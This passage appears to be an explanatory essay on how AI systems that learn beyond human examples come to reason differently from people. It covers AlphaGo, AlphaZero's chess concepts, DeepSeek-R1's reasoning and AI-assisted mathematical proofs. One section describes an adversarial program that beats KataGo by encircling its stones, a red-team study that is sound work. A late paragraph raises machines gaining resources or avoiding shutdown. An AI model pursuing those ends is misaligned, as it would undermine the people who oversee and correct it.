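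Silver and Sutton also want to change how machines get their rewards. People often judge a model's answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't learn a strategy that is better than its judges realize. A model that learned to write cake recipes from an expert's ratings, for instance, would never find a good recipe that the expert thought sounded disgusting. It could find one if its reward came from people who had eaten the cake.

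Silver and Sutton expect machines that learn beyond human examples to reason differently from people. A machine that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same. They also think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

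Training a model to imitate human text does not strictly limit it to human ability, because some text is harder to predict than to write. A physicist can copy a number from an instrument into a paper, but a network that predicts the number without seeing the instrument must have learned some physics. Even so, training a model only to imitate how physicists reason does little to make it reason better than they do.

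Chalmers calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, since beyond a certain point, making the copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Engineers could run the copy faster or connect many copies, but to get a better kind of thinker they would have to modify it or use another method. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning procedure and train for longer.

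If he is right, the methods that would make a machine most like us are poorly suited to making it more capable than we are. He similarly suspects that any brain enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best a first stage, because the biological part limits the speed of the whole and perhaps its abilities, and this would make Kurzweil's merger temporary.

### Go with and without human games

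Board games offer the clearest test of what human examples contribute, because DeepMind built one Go program that learned from human games and a successor that did not. The first, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Although it had learned from human games, it played a famous move in the second game that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand.

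AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and random moves. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played more like a person, predicting professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training.

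AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, but later favored variations that people had rarely used. It also learned some things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

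DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero, which also learned without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in its network. They tried to predict each concept from a weighted sum of the activities of a few units in the network, much as neuroscientists use networks to predict brain recordings. The concepts ranged from whether a player can capture the opponent's queen to a complete assessment of who is winning.

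Many human chess concepts were present in AlphaZero's internal activity. That activity accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in the overall position score from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose rules for judging positions people wrote by hand. Early in training, AlphaZero's own assessments depended mostly on how many pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces first. AlphaZero developed the concepts in much the same way in a second training run.

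The researchers also examined the positions where their prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. This happened partly because the two programs search differently. Stockfish follows an exchange of pieces to its end before it assesses the position, whereas AlphaZero may stop halfway, so its network has to detect that the queen is in danger.

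AlphaZero's choice of chess openings developed in the opposite direction from that of human players. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and over the centuries they tried a wider variety of openings. AlphaZero began by trying every first move about equally often and gradually narrowed its choice. It could start this way because it had no teacher to copy and playing badly did it no harm.

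AlphaZero can't have copied its concepts from people, so it must have learned them from the game. But McGrath and colleagues point out that their method shows only a correlation, so the network might not use these concepts to choose moves. Searching for human concepts also can't show how much else the network has learned.

### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have learned beyond those humans use. They found that its games contained features missing from human games. They then searched its network for concepts without starting from a list of human ones, and kept those that seemed new and that another network could learn. The journal PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.

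The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them with examples. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that used the same concept. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players, and some of the improvement could be due to practice with unusual puzzles. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what a machine discovers on its own.

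Schut and colleagues argue that AlphaZero and people play differently partly because they have different aims. AlphaZero learned to assess positions assuming that both sides will play as well as possible. A person may choose a slightly worse move to confuse a tired opponent, or avoid a better one because it leads to positions that are hard to calculate.

The grandmasters were learning concepts that the researchers had selected for being teachable. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many are beyond them.

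### A weakness that strong players do not have

Go programs can also fail in ways that strong human players don't. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

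Its best strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surround the ring and capture it. A strong human player would see the danger long before KataGo reacted. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Later training against the strategy made it less effective, but researchers found new attacks that worked.

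KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, so it had rarely met an opponent that played this way. But learning without human examples may not be the cause, because networks trained on photographs that people labelled also make mistakes no person would make. The defeats do show that a machine can be better than every human at a game without understanding it the way a human player does.

### What rewards did to written reasoning

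Language models can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did, because people need them to use human languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, came closer than most. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, rewarded it mainly for correct final answers and didn't rate the steps in between.

The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest for American school students rose from about 16 to 71 percent. Its reasoning grew longer, and it checked its work and went back to try other approaches, although nobody had specifically taught it to. These are recognizably human habits, and its pretraining data probably contained many examples of them. But its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through.

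For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for staying in one language. It found that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, which suggests that the reasoning easiest for people to follow isn't always the most effective for the model.

As of 2026, people could still follow at least some of advanced models' written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers could read Claude Haiku 4.5's private reasoning about a simple sum. Mathematicians quoted a passage of an OpenAI model's reasoning that included the line "Number fields deserve a closer look", which a colleague might have said. These examples don't show how readable such reasoning is in general, and a company can train a model to write clearly even if it otherwise wouldn't. Readable reasoning also doesn't guarantee a humanlike process, as Claude's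 explanation of how it added 36 and 59 showed.

### Familiar methods in AI proofs

In mathematics, experts can judge a machine's style as well as its results. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane.

Erdős had used a square grid to obtain many pairs of points exactly 1 unit apart. If neighbouring points are 1 unit apart, each point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid fivefold turns those distances of 5 into unit distances. In larger grids with better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

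The model found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. A grid corresponds to a simple number system made from whole numbers and the square root of −1. The model instead used increasingly complicated number systems, with no limit on their complexity. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a novel ingredient, but also traces crucial ideas in the proof to earlier mathematicians. Others had thought of using such number systems to look for counterexamples, but most experts probably believed the conjecture was true.

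Alon and colleagues found part of the argument needlessly complicated, because the model had used many prime numbers where one would do. The whole argument reads much like a brilliant first draft by a human mathematician. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who checked it, would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation.

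A second AI system later reached the same central idea. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), the system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, and produced a 22-page draft. Perhaps the problem leads any good mathematician to this idea, but the two models had probably read much of the same human mathematics.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Computers had formally checked about 42 percent of the main results.

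The most striking result was an OpenAI model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. If true, it would give mathematicians the best possible estimates of how prime numbers are distributed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that no zeros have a real part greater than some fixed number below 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) gives that number as 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another.

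Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a person who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal". Yet much of the method was familiar. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many ideas people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

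The writing was often less humanlike than the mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read a paper that solved one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step. Independent checkers confirmed it the next day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two separately written checking programs found no errors. For a while, mathematicians knew that the proof was correct without knowing how it worked.

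Claude had also written the proof in ordinary mathematical language, but the document ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge did not release it. Claude began the first theorem by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be more or less than 1/2. A human author would leave this out because any reader would know it.

The main idea, though, builds on human work. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had handled a version of the problem in a different number system. Stepanov's argument uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart in ordinary whole numbers. The new proof uses an analogue built from a chain of operations called theta lifts, which connect different kinds of mathematical objects.

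For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". They knew the operation, but he evidently thought few would have considered repeating it so many times.

Claude's style is difficult to separate from Alpöge's. Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting, and then Claude outpaced him. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skilful jockey on a fast horse.

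Mathematicians don't yet agree on how new the proof's ideas are. Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different ingredients from the October result. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

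So far the proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks more like a new connection between familiar areas of mathematics. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein explained the basic argument in 15 steps, which link prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions. Mathematicians have studied both for well over a century. The same article says that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in five days. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central logic for human readers on 2 December.

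These explanations suggest that much of what made the proof seem foreign was its length and presentation. But people wrote some of them with AI's help, and they are incomplete. In late November, Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depended on 13 statements it did not prove. A short account may also leave out whatever is hardest for people to follow.

The proofs are weaker evidence than AlphaZero about machines that learn without human examples, because they came from models first trained on human mathematics. But they show that a model can go beyond human results while still using mostly human methods.

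### What keeps machines close to people

Human language, human tasks and human approval keep machines similar to us in some respects. Companies need the models they sell to understand customers and write answers those customers can use. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to make its model's reasoning easier to read. If the persona selection account is right, a model may also keep playing a humanlike assistant while further training changes how it solves problems.

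But relying on human approval also limits what machines can achieve. If Silver and Sutton are right that people can't reward strategies they don't appreciate, developers who want the best results have a reason to rely less on human judgement. This is easiest in games, programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In these fields, a method can become very strange before anyone has a practical reason to object.

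Silver and Sutton propose a compromise in which people set the goal and measurements provide most of the feedback. If someone asked a machine to improve their fitness, for example, its reward could depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps. The person could also say whether they were satisfied, and the reward would change accordingly. This might keep the machine's goals close to the user's while leaving it free to find its own methods. Those methods could still include gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, if Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right.

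Machines may also play a growing part in designing their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. But if the share keeps growing, human choices will shape later designs less. A researcher may prefer a design because she understands it or because it reminds her of the brain, but an automated search that selects only for test scores would not favor designs for those reasons.

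Even a machine that learns entirely from results will learn a great deal about people if they are part of its environment. A machine rewarded for how much people enjoy its cakes has to learn what they like, including that some love cinnamon and others want the cake their grandmother made, but it can learn this without liking cake itself.
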